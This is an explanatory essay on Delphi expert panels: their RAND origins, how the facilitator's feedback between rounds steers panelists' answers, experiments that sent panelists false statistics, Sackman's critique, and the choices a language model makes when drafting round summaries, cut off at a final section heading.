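# AI-run Delphi panels and control of the summaries between rounds

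## What a Delphi panel is and what its facilitator decides

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions anonymously over two or more rounds, with a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Organisations use these panels to forecast when a technology will arrive, draft clinical guidelines or compare policy options when data and formal models are not enough. The experts, known as panelists, do not meet. They send their answers to a facilitator, the person or team who sets the questions, collects the replies, sends out the round summary and decides when to stop. The summary may contain statistics, reasons or both, and in most panels it is all that panelists learn about one another's views. People used to write these summaries, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have begun to draft them. This raises the question of how much whoever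 writes the summary can influence the panel's answer.

### Origins at RAND

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. In the first exercise, panelists took the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimated which American industries he should bomb and how many atomic bombs he would need to cut munitions output by a set amount. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), an early handbook, explains that RAND used opinion because the alternative was a computer model almost too big for the machines of the early 1950s, and guesses about Soviet policy would have dominated the model's results anyway.

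*Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) reports that seven experts filled in five questionnaires about a week apart and were interviewed after the first and the third. At the start, the largest estimate of the number of bombs to drop was about 100 times the smallest; by the end, it was about three times the smallest. But the experts' lists of targets stayed quite different, with only the steel industry common to all of them.

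Sources differ on when the method began. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), a RAND report by one of the inventors, dates the introduction of repeated rounds with feedback to 1953, while heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* dates RAND's report on the bombing question to November 1951. The method first appeared in a journal in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963), which described a series of questionnaires "interspersed with controlled opinion feedback". A year later, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer used six panels to forecast science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons up to fifty years ahead, and industry adopted the method. Linstone and Turoff estimated that the number of studies was in the hundreds in 1969 and might have reached the thousands by 1974. Japan's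 science-policy institute NISTEP ran nine national Delphi surveys between 1971 and 2009 (Daye, 2018).

### The faults of committees and the four features

RAND's researchers distrusted committees, and Dalkey (1967) gave three reasons in *Delphi*. A group's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and success in swaying the group does not correlate significantly with competence. Much of the talk is noise, irrelevant or redundant material that obscures what is useful. Groups also place a high value on compromise. Brown added that people are unwilling to abandon opinions they have voiced in public.

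The early evidence that Delphi improves on group discussion was modest. In one RAND test, two groups of five graduate students answered twenty factual questions. For each question, one group held a structured discussion and the other filled out anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7, a difference that Dalkey himself called statistically insignificant when taken alone. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, later counted five studies in which Delphi outperformed ordinary groups, one in which it did worse, and one tie. They also warned that researchers had mostly tested simplified versions of the procedure on students.

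Rowe and Wright define the Delphi method by four features: anonymity, iteration, controlled feedback and statistical aggregation. Dalkey counted three because he treated iteration as part of feedback. Anonymity means panelists answer by private questionnaire, so that nobody defers to a famous or outspoken panelist. Iteration means they answer again in later rounds and can change their minds without losing face. Controlled feedback means the facilitator tells them between rounds what the others answered. Statistical aggregation means the group's answer is the mean or median of the last round's answers, so the panelists don't have to agree. Dalkey regarded a spread of opinion in the final round as the normal outcome.

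Controlled feedback was meant to reduce noise by filtering it out, so somebody has to decide what counts as noise. Dalkey describes all contact between panelists as running through formal channels "controlled by experimenters", which was considered an advantage in 1967.

### A small panel, round by round

Suppose a transport ministry asks seven experts to predict the year when half of all new heavy lorries sold in Europe will be electric. It also asks each expert for a rationale, a written reason for the answer. The panel and its numbers are invented.

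| Panelist | Round 1 | Rationale | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2031 | Battery prices keep falling | 2033 |
| 2 | 2033 | Electric lorries cost less to run | 2034 |
| 3 | 2034 | Cities will ban diesel | 2036 |
| 4 | 2036 | Vans followed a similar path | 2037 |
| 5 | 2040 | Small hauliers buy late | 2040 |
| 6 | 2045 | Motorways lack chargers | 2042 |
| 7 | 2060 | Depots wait years for a grid connection | 2055 |

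After round 1, the facilitator sends everyone a short message reporting that the median answer is 2036 and that the middle half of the answers runs from 2033 to 2045. The facilitator adds that panelists who expect an early date cite battery prices and running costs, while those who expect a late one cite slow grid connections, and asks whether anyone would like to revise their answer.

Six of the seven do. The new median, which becomes the panel's answer, is 2037. The middle half of the answers now runs from 2034 to 2042, a range of eight years instead of twelve. This fall in the spread of answers from one round to the next is called convergence, and most of it usually happens at this point. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that answers drew together mainly between the first and second rounds. Convergence doesn't show whether 2037 is a better forecast than 2036,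 because a panel can also converge on a wrong date.

The message left out diesel bans, vans, small hauliers and motorway chargers. A different facilitator, working from the same seven forms, could have reported the mean instead of the median. Panelist 7's answer raises the mean to almost 2040. That facilitator could also have opened with the grid and the chargers and given battery prices half a line. Everything in that summary would have been true, but the panelists would have revised their answers against a date nearly four years later than the median.

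### Notation

Write x(j, r) for panelist j's answer in round r. Then

x(j, r) = h(j, Q, E, F(r − 1))

where Q is the question as the facilitator worded it, E is the evidence that panelist j has (including the memory of earlier answers), and F(r − 1) is the summary of the round before. The function h stands for however that panelist turns these things into an answer, which nobody observes directly. In round 1 there is no summary, so F(0) is empty. After the last round, R, the group's answer is the median of x(1, R), x(2, R) and so on through the panel.

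The summary has its own formula:

F(r) = S(A(r))

Here A(r) is the full set of answers and rationales from round r, and S is whatever the summary writer, a person or model, does to summarize them. In the lorry panel, A(1) is seven dates with seven reasons, and F(1) is the short message.

Steering here means movement in the panel's answers that F(r − 1) caused and that reading A(r − 1) in full would not have caused, whether or not anybody intended it. Panelist 1's shift from 2031 to 2033 does not prove steering, since panelist 1 might have made the same shift after reading all seven forms. An ordinary panel produces no record of how panelists would have answered after reading every form, because they receive only F.

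### The facilitator's decisions

The summary is one of seven things that the facilitator settles, roughly in this order.

| Decision | What the facilitator settles | What panelists can see |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | Whom to invite, and how many | Their own invitation; sometimes a list of members |
| Question wording | What to ask, and in which terms | The final wording, without the rejected drafts |
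| Contents of the summary | Which statistics, whose reasons, at what length and in what order | The summary, without the material it omits |
| Revision of statements | How a statement changes between rounds | The new text, without the comments behind the change |
| Consensus threshold | The level of agreement at which a statement counts as accepted, for example 75% of panelists | The figure, if the facilitator announces it |
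| Stopping | Whether to hold another round | That no new questionnaire arrives |
| Final report | Which results to publish, and how to describe dissent | The report, if the client releases it |

Rowe and Wright recommend a panel of five to twenty experts from different specialities, though the experiments they cite found no clear difference in accuracy between three-person and eleven-person panels. Expertise is less strictly defined. Brown mentions standing among peers, years of experience, access to information and the expert's own opinion of their competence as possible criteria, and the facilitator chooses among them.

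In the classical version, panelists helped shape the questions. They began with an open round in which they named the issues that mattered, and the facilitator merged their lists into a questionnaire. Most later panels skip that round to save effort, which leaves the questions to the facilitator. Linstone and Turoff say one common reason Delphi studies fail is that the monitor team (their term for the facilitator) overspecifies the questions and so imposes its own view of the problem.

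Facilitators choose the contents of the summary by convention more than by rule. They usually report the median and the quartiles, the two values that bound the middle half of the answers. In the scheme that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) set out in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, panelists outside that range then have to defend their answers or think again. In the lorry panel, only panelists 1 and 7 would have had to give reasons, which would have put the burden of proof on the two people furthest from the rest of the panel. Rowe and Wright tentatively prefer rationales from everyone, partly because two people can give the same number for quite different reasons. A facilitator can also add outside material. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) found in *The Delphi Method, IV* that including one relevant fact with the statistics made groups more accurate and led to more changed answers.

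A facilitator can let panelists help revise the statements. Brown reports that when the American company TRW asked 27 of its technologists to list future inventions, it compiled the lists and sent the whole document back to each of them, inviting them to edit freely in their own fields. Panelists could therefore correct the compiler's wording, which they can't do when a facilitator redrafts the statements alone and sends out only the new version.

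The facilitator chooses the rule for when the panel stops. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a 2023 review, gives three options: when answers are stable, when the panel reaches consensus, or after a number of rounds fixed in advance. The same panel could end at different points under each rule. In the RAND test with ten students, the questionnaire answers were more accurate after the second round than after the fourth, so the choice can affect the quality of the result as well as the length of the exercise. Rowe and Wright leave the decision to the facilitator and call it a mistake to add rounds in the hope of forcing agreement on people who have good reasons to disagree.

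Outsiders can rarely check a Delphi panel's final report against the panellists' responses. McKiernan (2007) warns that a facilitator must analyse the opinions without bias and distribute them evenly to avoid manipulation, but notes that many Delphi studies are confidential to the client, so the literature contains little evidence of whether facilitators do this.

### What anonymity leaves panelists unable to check

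Anonymity itself hides only names. A facilitator could still send every panelist all the answers and reasons, and Rowe and Wright's advice comes close to that. But anonymity prevents panelists from bypassing the facilitator, because they do not know whom to ask. A committee member who finds the minutes one-sided can ask a colleague what she meant, and the others in the room heard her too. A Delphi panelist can compare the summary only with his own response. In the lorry example, Panelist 6 can see that the message leaves out motorway chargers, but cannot tell whether anyone else raised them, or whether the facilitator dropped the point for space or for some other reason.

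Linstone and Turoff held that the honesty of the monitor team is no more of a worry than that of any study group, and that misrepresentation is probably more likely to come to light in a Delphi summary than in an ordinary group report. That seems right for crude falsification, since a panelist whose answer has vanished or changed may well complain. It is less convincing for emphasis and order, because panelists can find their own points in the text but cannot judge whether the summary gives the panel's views in proportion. Linstone and Turoff's own list of ways a Delphi can fail includes facilitators who ignore disagreement until discouraged dissenters drop out, leaving an artificial consensus. Readers of the result may not notice these distortions either. Dalkey remarked that systematic procedures lend an air of objectivity that "may or may not be spurious", and that groups accept Delphi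 results more readily than those of less formal discussion.

The nominal group technique reduces this dependence by having members present and clarify their ideas to one another directly. They write the ideas down alone beforehand and vote in private afterward. The drawback is that members know whose idea each one is. Rowe and Wright found no compelling evidence that the technique makes a group's judgments more accurate than Delphi does.

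### Three jobs for language models

In 1968, Brown expected that each Delphi expert would soon have a console linked to a computer that processed the answers and returned the results, and RAND was already running small trials. Linstone and Turoff described a "real-time Delphi" in which a program largely replaced the monitor team. Such a program compiled results by preset rules, and anyone with the raw answers could recalculate a median. A language model writes new text each time, and no written rules specify the choices behind that text.

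Language models now do three separate jobs in Delphi panels. The first is writing the round summary, which means carrying out S. Valona Intelligence, a vendor of market-intelligence software, describes AI that finds recurring themes in written answers and drafts a summary for the facilitator to review, and it calls human oversight essential. That review is worth little unless the facilitator also reads the answers. The second job is rewriting the statements on which the panel votes. This changes Q between rounds, so agreement may rise because of the new wording even if no panelist's opinion has changed. The third job is answering the questions. A simulated panelist is a language model prompted to reply as an expert would, often from a persona (a short description of a background and outlook), and its output replaces x(j, r).

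The three jobs carry different risks, because people can still resist a biased summary, whereas a biased simulated panelist's answers count directly toward the median. The procedure does not stop a facilitator from giving all three jobs to the same model, which would then summarise its own answers to questions it had reworded.

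## How feedback between rounds changes panelists' answers

A summary writer's influence on a panel depends on how panelists respond to the summary. Researchers have tested this since the late 1960s, first by comparing kinds of honest feedback and later by sending panelists made-up statistics. In all of these experiments, both the feedback writers and the panelists were human.

### What honest feedback does to accuracy

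In the 1970 experiment, Dalkey and colleagues at RAND tested whether panelists would do better if they saw more detail about the group. They put twenty general-information questions to two groups and let them revise their answers after some form of feedback. Individual percentiles brought no improvement over the median and quartiles. Only the relevant fact, mentioned earlier, made the answers more accurate. But the researchers could pick a fact they knew to be relevant because the questions had known answers, while a facilitator running a forecast has to guess which facts are relevant.

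In most studies, panels end up more accurate than they began. Rowe and Wright compared Delphi's final answers with the plain average of answers from people who had not seen one another's views, often the same panel in its first round. The results favoured Delphi in twelve studies, showed no substantial difference in two and went against it in two. Only five of the twelve reported significant gains, and two of those five may be separate analyses of the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could have been due to chance, or only under certain conditions. In one of the two studies that went against Delphi, the panels became less accurate on seven of eight questions.

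The count also mixes two effects, because a panelist in round 2 has both seen the feedback and had a second chance to think. To separate them, researchers need a control group that answers again without feedback. Rowe and Wright cite two such studies, from 1982 and 1984, which suggest that feedback was superfluous or even harmful. They blame the kind of feedback that experimenters tend to use, often just a mean or median. That explanation doesn't fit the 1982 study, whose panelists did receive some written arguments, and for that study Rowe and Wright point to the choice of panelists and task instead.

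Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, compared people who repeated their forecasts without feedback, people who first saw the group's means and medians, and people who first read reasons but saw no averages. Accuracy improved most among those who read reasons. They were less inclined than the others to change their forecasts, but their changes tended to be toward the right answer. The other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to bring them closer to it.

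The feedback that moved people least improved their forecasts most, which is a problem for anyone who judges a Delphi panel by how closely its answers converge. Best (1974) similarly found that averages with reasons led to more accurate judgments than averages alone. It is less clear whether panelists benefit from hearing the reasons spoken, as they do in the nominal group technique. Of the six comparisons between that technique and Delphi that Rowe and Wright list, two favoured the nominal group technique, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi.

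### Learning from a reason and conforming to a number

Rowe and Wright describe the effect of a reason as informational influence and the effect of the group's position as normative influence. In the lorry panel, panelist 1 moved from 2031 to 2033 after a message that gave the median as 2036 and mentioned slow grid connections. Suppose the facilitator then told the panel that the median had been a typing error. If panelist 1 had moved because of the grid, the correction would give no reason to revise again, since depots would still wait years for a connection, but if the group's apparent expectation of a later date had prompted the move, panelist 1 would no longer have a reason for it. The questionnaire records only the answer, 2033, so it doesn't show which influence caused the change.

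Panelists may not know which of these happened. In a chapter of the 1975 Delphi handbook, Dalkey lists honesty among the requirements for a good estimate, meaning that people report what they actually believe. He writes that most people can tell whether they are doing so. But some appeared to lose this ability in the psychologist Solomon Asch's group-pressure experiments, where people heard others give wrong answers before giving their own. Delphi panelists don't answer in front of the group, but they still see where it stands.

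Following the group's number can be reasonable. Rowe and Wright give the diameter of Jupiter as an example of a question on which a panelist may know nothing. Such a panelist has no particular reason to prefer their own guess to the middle of everyone's guesses. But if the others know just as little, the panel converges on a figure no better than the one it began with.

Experts should be harder to sway, because they have reasons for their first answer and will want reasons to change it, though the evidence for this is slight. In a 1971 study that Rowe and Wright review, Jolson and Rossow ran separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. In another study from the review, Delphi brought no improvement, but the panelists had all started with the same information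 and so had nothing to teach one another. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that a change of opinion after group deliberation is most likely to be appropriate when the members differ from one another and the minority view has some protection.

Researchers who study real panels usually can't check accuracy, so they measure how much answers change. *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* reports a randomised trial in a working Delphi panel, where some experts saw their own first ratings in the feedback and others did not. The researchers recorded the percentage of items on which experts changed their opinion, how far they moved toward the group response, and how much agreement rose. These are sensible measures of influence, but an expert who learned something could score the same on all three as one who gave in.

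### The pull of a number as a formula

A simple rule describes a panelist who responds to the group's number and to nothing else:

x' = x + w(F − x)

Here x is the panelist's current answer, F is the median given in the summary, and x' is the panelist's answer in the next round. The weight w is how much the panelist defers to the group, from 0 (ignoring the median) to 1 (adopting it). The rule is one guess at the function h from the first section, and it leaves out the reasons.

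In an invented panel, five people answer 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and each has a weight of 0.3. The table shows what happens when the facilitator reports the true median, 40, and when the facilitator claims it is 70.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 after a true median of 40 | Round 2 after a false median of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 20 | 26 | 35 |
| Panelist B | 30 | 33 | 42 |
| Panelist C | 40 | 40 | 49 |
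| Panelist D | 50 | 47 | 56 |
| Panelist E | 60 | 54 | 63 |
| Median | 40 | 40 | 49 |
| Highest minus lowest | 40 | 28 | 28 |

With honest feedback, the panelists' answers move closer together but the median stays the same. This is true even if the panelists have different weights, as long as each weight is between 0 and 1. Panelists below the median move up and those above it move down, but none of them pass it, and a panelist at the median stays there. An honest median can therefore narrow the spread, but it can't improve the panel's answer. Any improvement has to come from something else, such as a reason, a new fact or a second thought. This may be one reason averages did so little for accuracy in Rowe and Wright's experiment. It also shows that the lorry panel was responding to more than the median. Its answer rose from 2036 to 2037 because panelist 4 moved from 2036 to 2037, and the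 median alone would have kept panelist 4 at 2036.

Showing panelists their actual mean can help a little more. If they all give it the same weight when revising their answers, the mean doesn't change. If the panelists who are most wrong defer to it the most, the mean moves toward the truth. It can also move away from the truth if the best-informed panelist defers the most.

The false median shifts the whole panel. Panelist C moves from 40 to 49, and so does the true median. If the facilitator reports 70 again, C moves to 55.3, and after a third false report to 59.7. After n false reports, C's answer is 70 − 30 × 0.7ⁿ, which approaches 70 in ever smaller steps.

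The spread, however, shrinks by the same amount in both columns of the table. If two panelists give answers x₁ and x₂ and have the same weight, their next answers differ by

x₁' − x₂' = (1 − w)(x₁ − x₂)

and F has dropped out. The gap between them closes by 30% whether the facilitator reported the real median or invented one. Convergence therefore tells an onlooker how much panelists defer to the number, without telling them whether the number was right.

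A false summary can also become partly true as panelists move toward it. When the facilitator first reports 70, the figure is 30 too high. After the panel revises its answers, it is only 21 too high, and if the facilitator repeats it, 14.7 too high a round later. The facilitator could instead lie only once. After one false report the true median is 49, and the facilitator can honestly report 49 from then on. Under this rule the median will stay there while the answers move closer to it. The final report can then correctly state that five experts converged on 49, and only the round 1 forms will show that they started around 40.

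The rule has an obvious weakness, which is that its panelists have no memory. A person who first answered 40 presumably had some basis for it and may drift back. A second term can represent this:

x' = x + w(F − x) + a(x₀ − x)

where x₀ is the panelist's first answer and a is the strength of its pull. Keep w at 0.3 and set a at 0.5. After one false report of 70, panelist C still moves to 49. But if the facilitator then reports the true median, C goes back to 44.5 and then to 42.25, so that a single falsehood wears off. If the facilitator keeps reporting 70, C settles at about 51, well short of the false figure but 11 above the original answer. Both weights are invented. How real panelists behave is a matter for experiment, and a few researchers have tried it.

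### Panels that received false statistics

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, falsified one item in a panel about transport planning. Their participants met in class and proposed 77 objectives for a hypothetical transport facility. The researchers grouped these into nine goals, and the participants rated the importance of each goal on a scale that ran up to 9. After every round, they saw a histogram of the group's ratings and the mean. Participants whose ratings were far from the mean also wrote a brief explanation, which the researchers edited and returned with the next round's feedback.

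After the first round, the researchers altered the histogram for the third goal, which was to keep construction and operating costs down, so that it showed a markedly lower mean. They chose this goal because the group already agreed on it fairly well and considered it important, so a false result would be surprising. A number of participants then lowered their ratings toward the false mean. They could have ignored the false histogram (w = 0 in the formula) or rebelled by raising their ratings to pull the group back up (a negative w).

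The researchers then went back to honest feedback, and by the third round the ratings looked much as they had at the start. Scheibe and colleagues suggest that participants compared the second histogram with the false one, concluded that the group was moving toward their own original view, and felt free to return to it. This is a plausible guess made after the results were in. If it is right, panelists notice the direction in which the group seems to be moving as well as its position, and the formula has no term for direction.

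The paper also reports a small lasting shift toward the lower end of the scale, which the researchers attribute to their "gerrymandering". The evidence for this is weak, and less convincing than the temporary shift in round 2. Between the first and fourth rounds, the mean rating for the cost goal changed by 0.28 points, but the means for four of the eight goals with honest feedback changed by more than that, one of them by 0.9. The false histogram may have caused the change in the cost goal's rating, but ordinary drift would explain it equally well.

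A later experiment allowed a much better comparison. In 1977, two groups of thirty US Air Force officers studying for master's degrees in business administration answered a questionnaire of thirty factual statements. The experimenter gave one group false group statistics on fifteen of the statements and the other group false statistics on the remaining fifteen. Because he misled only one group about each statement, comparing the two groups makes it possible to separate the effect of the false figure from whatever panelists would have done on a second try. Another group of officers took part in a similar study about values instead of facts.

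The false statistics were highly effective at moving the panels' answers to the values the experimenter had chosen, and more so with additional rounds. They also significantly affected how far the answers converged and how stable they became. Many facilitators stop when answers are stable, so in a panel like this one, the false figures would have influenced the facilitator's signal to stop.

Panelists judging a factual statement have little to go on if they don't know the fact. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) used a task that participants could work out for themselves. People with a background in mathematics estimated the areas of irregular shapes over several rounds in an online panel, and Tolon presented invented figures as the group's response. Most participants tended to move toward those figures, and repetition strengthened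 the effect.

Tolon concludes that expertise in the subject is not enough to make someone a good Delphi panelist, which seems hard on the participants. The procedure asks people to reconsider their answers after seeing what their peers think, and these participants did so. If a roomful of mathematicians appears to disagree with your estimate of an area, you can reasonably suspect that you made a mistake. The invented figures misled participants through a habit that would serve panelists well if the figures were real.

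In both of these experiments, more rounds made the deception more effective, while the transport panel recovered within a round. The most likely explanation for this difference is that Scheibe and colleagues falsified the feedback only once. This fits the version of the formula that gives panelists a memory, in which the effect of one false report fades but repeated false reports leave a lasting shift. However, the three studies differ in many other ways, including their tasks and participants, so this explanation remains uncertain.

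The two studies found opposite changes in confidence. The Air Force officers rated their own competence during the exercise, and those who received false statistics became less confident overall, whatever level they had started from. The distance between an officer's first estimate and the reported median had no consistent effect on the change. Among Tolon's participants, confidence mostly rose over the rounds, perhaps because people grow surer of a visual task as they repeat it, or perhaps because seeing themselves move into line with the group reassured them. Dalkey described the self-rating as the only visible index of a panelist's certainty, and had found it more useful for judging group estimates than individual ones. But if self-ratings can either rise or fall after false feedback, a facilitator can't treat a panel's confidence as evidence that it received an honest summary.

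### Sackman's charge of "specious consensus"

Sackman (1975), writing at RAND two years before the Air Force experiment, made the most sweeping attack on Delphi feedback in *Delphi Critique*. He examined about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that institutions, companies and governments stop using the conventional method until experiments had established its principles. Much of the book is about how Delphi falls short of the American Psychological Association's standards for questionnaires in sampling, reliability and item wording. His argument about feedback concerns what agreement in a Delphi panel means.

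Sackman reserves the term "authentic consensus" for agreement that people reach by learning from one another and arguing the issue out, which he says Delphi does not produce. Panelists answer independently only in the first round. After that, they know the median, and they know that the final report will present a median as the best estimate. In effect, the facilitator has told them the correct answer to a question that nobody can check. Facilitators often ask only the panelists with extreme answers to justify themselves, so agreeing with the middle also saves work. By the third or fourth round, even stubborn panelists may give way to spare everyone another round of the same questions.

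He supports this with Dalkey's own 1969 report, in which panelists who saw only the medians reached as much consensus as those who also saw reasons. He argues that if reasons don't increase agreement, they can't be why panelists agree.

Sackman's main evidence is a perception experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. A single fixed point of light in a completely dark room appears to wander, because the eye has no frame of reference. Sherif asked people to estimate how far it moved. Their estimates differed widely when they were alone. When they sat in groups of two or three and heard one another's figures, their estimates converged, and by the fourth session the group had a shared norm. Sherif could also shift the estimates with a remark, such as telling someone that they were underestimating the movement. Sackman found the resemblance to Delphi startling. Delphi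 panels also converge most after the first feedback and have mostly finished converging by the third or fourth round.

Comparing the first-round spread with later agreement is most informative when panelists have almost nothing to go on. Sackman cites a 1971 forecast of home information services by Paul Baran. First-round estimates of the average value of a transaction in a cashless society ranged from one cent to $100, and estimates of how many households would have the service five years after its introduction ranged from 5% to 90%. If such a panel agrees by round 3, it is hard to believe that its members learned the answer in the meantime. Sackman complains that most investigators do not publish the first-round spread, which would show readers how much the answers converged.

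The comparison is weaker where panelists know different things. People watching a point of light have no reason to prefer one estimate over another, whereas the depot manager in the lorry panel knows something about the grid that the battery specialist does not. Jolson and Rossow's results suggest that the comparison applies better to questions outside the panelists' field, where their panels behaved more as Sackman would predict and accuracy fell over the rounds. But Sackman doubts that expertise protects panelists much. He cites a study for Bell Canada in which 25 housewives and 26 experts forecast the future of communication services in the home, and their answers differed remarkably little. Tolon's results with mathematicians, thirty years later, also support his view.

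He also objects, correctly, that showing panelists the group's median changes the question, so comparing the spread between rounds means comparing answers to two different questions. In the notation of the first section, panelists respond to Q and E in round 1, and to Q, E and F(1) in round 2. The second answer still has value, since a panel exists to let people answer with more information. But anyone who reports the narrower spread as growing agreement about the original question should also state what panelists saw between rounds.

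### What Delphi's defenders can answer

The best answer to Sackman is that Rowe and Wright found improved accuracy in most of the studies they counted, since a panel's answer would not tend to improve if panelists merely drifted toward the median. Their count can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of thinking twice. The 1996 experiment included people who thought twice without feedback, and panelists who read reasons improved more than they did, so some panelists do learn from each other. The experiment also supports part of Sackman's complaint, because averages without reasons produced larger and less useful changes, but Rowe and Wright don't recommend the version of Delphi he was attacking.

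Defenders can also reply that consensus is not the purpose of a Delphi panel for Dalkey or for Rowe and Wright. Scheibe and colleagues proposed that facilitators stop measuring consensus and check instead whether the distribution of answers has stopped changing. A panel that has split into two camps can then finish that way, and the report can describe both. This is a good rule, but Sackman objected to what facilitators actually do, and a narrow range of dates impresses a client more than one that stretches from next year to never. Scheibe and colleagues noted that in panels on policies and values, where there is no true answer to score against, researchers judged feedback by how much consensus it produced and how quickly, a measure on which the most coercive feedback would score best.

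The remaining dispute is whether open discussion works better than Delphi. Sackman wanted open argument between people who could be held to account, and thought Delphi's filters neutralised disagreement when a new subject needed it most. Defenders pointed to experiments such as Campbell's 1966 dissertation, in which students forecast sixteen economic indicators and the Delphi panels beat the groups that met in person. Sackman called this a straw man because the groups had no leader, a fixed time for each indicator, and compulsory open polls, which he thought no sensible committee would adopt. He preferred a 1970 study by Farquhar, in which people estimating a complex software job did substantially better face to face. Rowe and Wright, whose later count favours Delphi, concede that the groups in such experiments are highly simplified versions of real ones. Although Sackman called for Delphi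 to be abandoned, he also concluded that neither method is better in general and that investigators should combine them as the task requires.

### Reasons that nobody falsified

After describing how easily Sherif could shift people's estimates, Sackman claims that a Delphi director who selects the verbal feedback can shift opinions "with corresponding ease". This claim has had much less testing. Sackman offers no experiment to support it, only the analogy with Sherif's light experiments.

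The experiments with false feedback all falsified numbers, so they do not supply the missing evidence. The transport panel received an altered histogram without written comments, because participants had not yet written any. The Air Force officers and Tolon's mathematicians received false statistics. In each case the experimenter told panelists something untrue about the group's answers, whereas a summary writer can leave out the motorway chargers and give battery prices an extra sentence without saying anything untrue.

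People in the 1996 study, which used honest feedback, were less inclined to change their forecasts after reading reasons than after seeing averages. This suggests that a summary writer who can only choose among real reasons has less power over the panel than one who can invent a median. However, a panelist who accepts a reason has grounds for the new answer and may keep it when the next round's statistics differ, unlike the participants in the transport panel. Selecting reasons might therefore lead fewer panelists to change their answers, but a larger share of them might keep the new ones. Testing this would require two panels with the same first-round answers and the same true median, one given a balanced set of rationales and the other given only those that favour an early date.

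## How a language model writes the round summary

A language model writes a round summary by condensing a stack of forms into a page of text. This takes a series of choices, and each one can leave out something from the forms even if every sentence in the summary is true.

People who write summaries by hand make the same choices. In *Developing a consensus patient safety curriculum for junior doctors in Taiwan*, a protocol for a medical Delphi panel, the researchers plan to collate comments by statement and sort them into categories. One researcher will then draft the summaries, the team will review them, and panelists will receive the key points anonymously. If anyone doubts the result, the team can show them the categories. A model that receives all the forms in one prompt and returns a finished text leaves no such record unless the facilitator asks for one.

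Writing the summary still has six steps: collecting the answers and rationales, grouping the reasons, choosing which to keep, compressing them, labelling majorities and outliers, and adding statistics. The lorry panel, with seven dates and seven reasons, is small enough to follow through all six.

### From seven forms to one message

Some detail is lost before the model reads anything, because panelists leave it off the form. Panelist 7 wrote that depots wait years for a grid connection. They may have had one country in mind, or only the largest depots, but the summary can't include that if the form doesn't. Some designers of automated panels keep the answers short on purpose. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), which used language models as the experts, asked for short responses, partly to save computing and partly to make the organising model's work easier. But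 short answers leave out detail before anyone can judge whether the panel needed it.

Next, the model groups the reasons. All seven reasons in the lorry panel are different, so none is more common than any other. If the model groups falling battery prices and low running costs under "cost", cost becomes the most common reason, given by two panelists. If it keeps those apart and groups motorway chargers and grid connections under "charging", charging becomes the most common. Either grouping is defensible. The second hides a useful difference, since a government can pay for motorway chargers, while a depot has to wait for its network operator to provide a grid connection.

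Different models can therefore produce different leading reasons from the same forms. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which is about comments that citizens send to governments, studies the variation between models and prompts. It also cites an earlier test in which models did not consistently reproduce the themes human experts had found in the same material.

The model then has to choose which groups to keep, and frequency is the obvious rule. Human facilitators use it too. For *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), the researchers read and discussed every comment their panel made on each item, but they analysed only items with at least three dissimilar comments, so a single decisive objection would not have been enough. They published this rule, whereas a model's summary doesn't show when a reason has been dropped because only one panelist gave it.

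With very large groups, some of the selection happens before the model reads anything. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a system that sorts reviews and social media posts by topic, sentiment and emotion, and gives the model a balanced sample. These samples covered more topics than random samples did. A panel of twenty experts doesn't need this step, because all their answers fit in one prompt.

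Compression removes the details that would let other panelists check a reason. Suppose panelist 7 had written that depots with more than twenty lorries wait four to seven years for a connection, and that almost none have applied. Another panelist could calculate that a depot applying in 2027 would get its power between 2031 and 2034. "Some panelists expect grid delays" is a true summary of this, but nobody could calculate those dates from it. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), researchers had a model reduce each speech to its issues, positions, arguments and proposals before it summarised the debate. This reserves a place for each speaker's argument, but the model still determines how much of the argument is included.

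Labels such as "most panelists" let the summary writer give different impressions of the same answers. Five of the seven lorry panelists gave a date of 2040 or earlier, and five gave a date of 2034 or later. A summary can truthfully report that most panelists expect the change by 2040, which makes it seem sooner, or that most expect it no sooner than 2034, which makes it seem later. The word "outlier" has a similar problem, because it describes an answer's position relative to the others but not the reasons for it.

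A model can also mislabel a point as consensus. Singh (2026), in *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, tuned prompts on British parliamentary debates and found that the model often reported points of consensus that several speakers had not endorsed. The study is a bachelor's thesis that used a small open model, so it is weak evidence about the best current systems.

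The statistics are the easiest part of the summary to get right, and a facilitator does not need a language model for them. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), each panelist received the full distribution of the previous round's answers alongside their own. Ordinary software can produce this. For the lorry panel, it could print all seven dates on one line, and the facilitator would not have to choose between mean and median.

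Reasons are harder to send in full, and panelists often see none of the original comments. In *Development of a menopause-specific questionnaire*, for example, the expert group received thematic summaries of the comments, and participants could not see individual responses.

### Whether minority reasons survive

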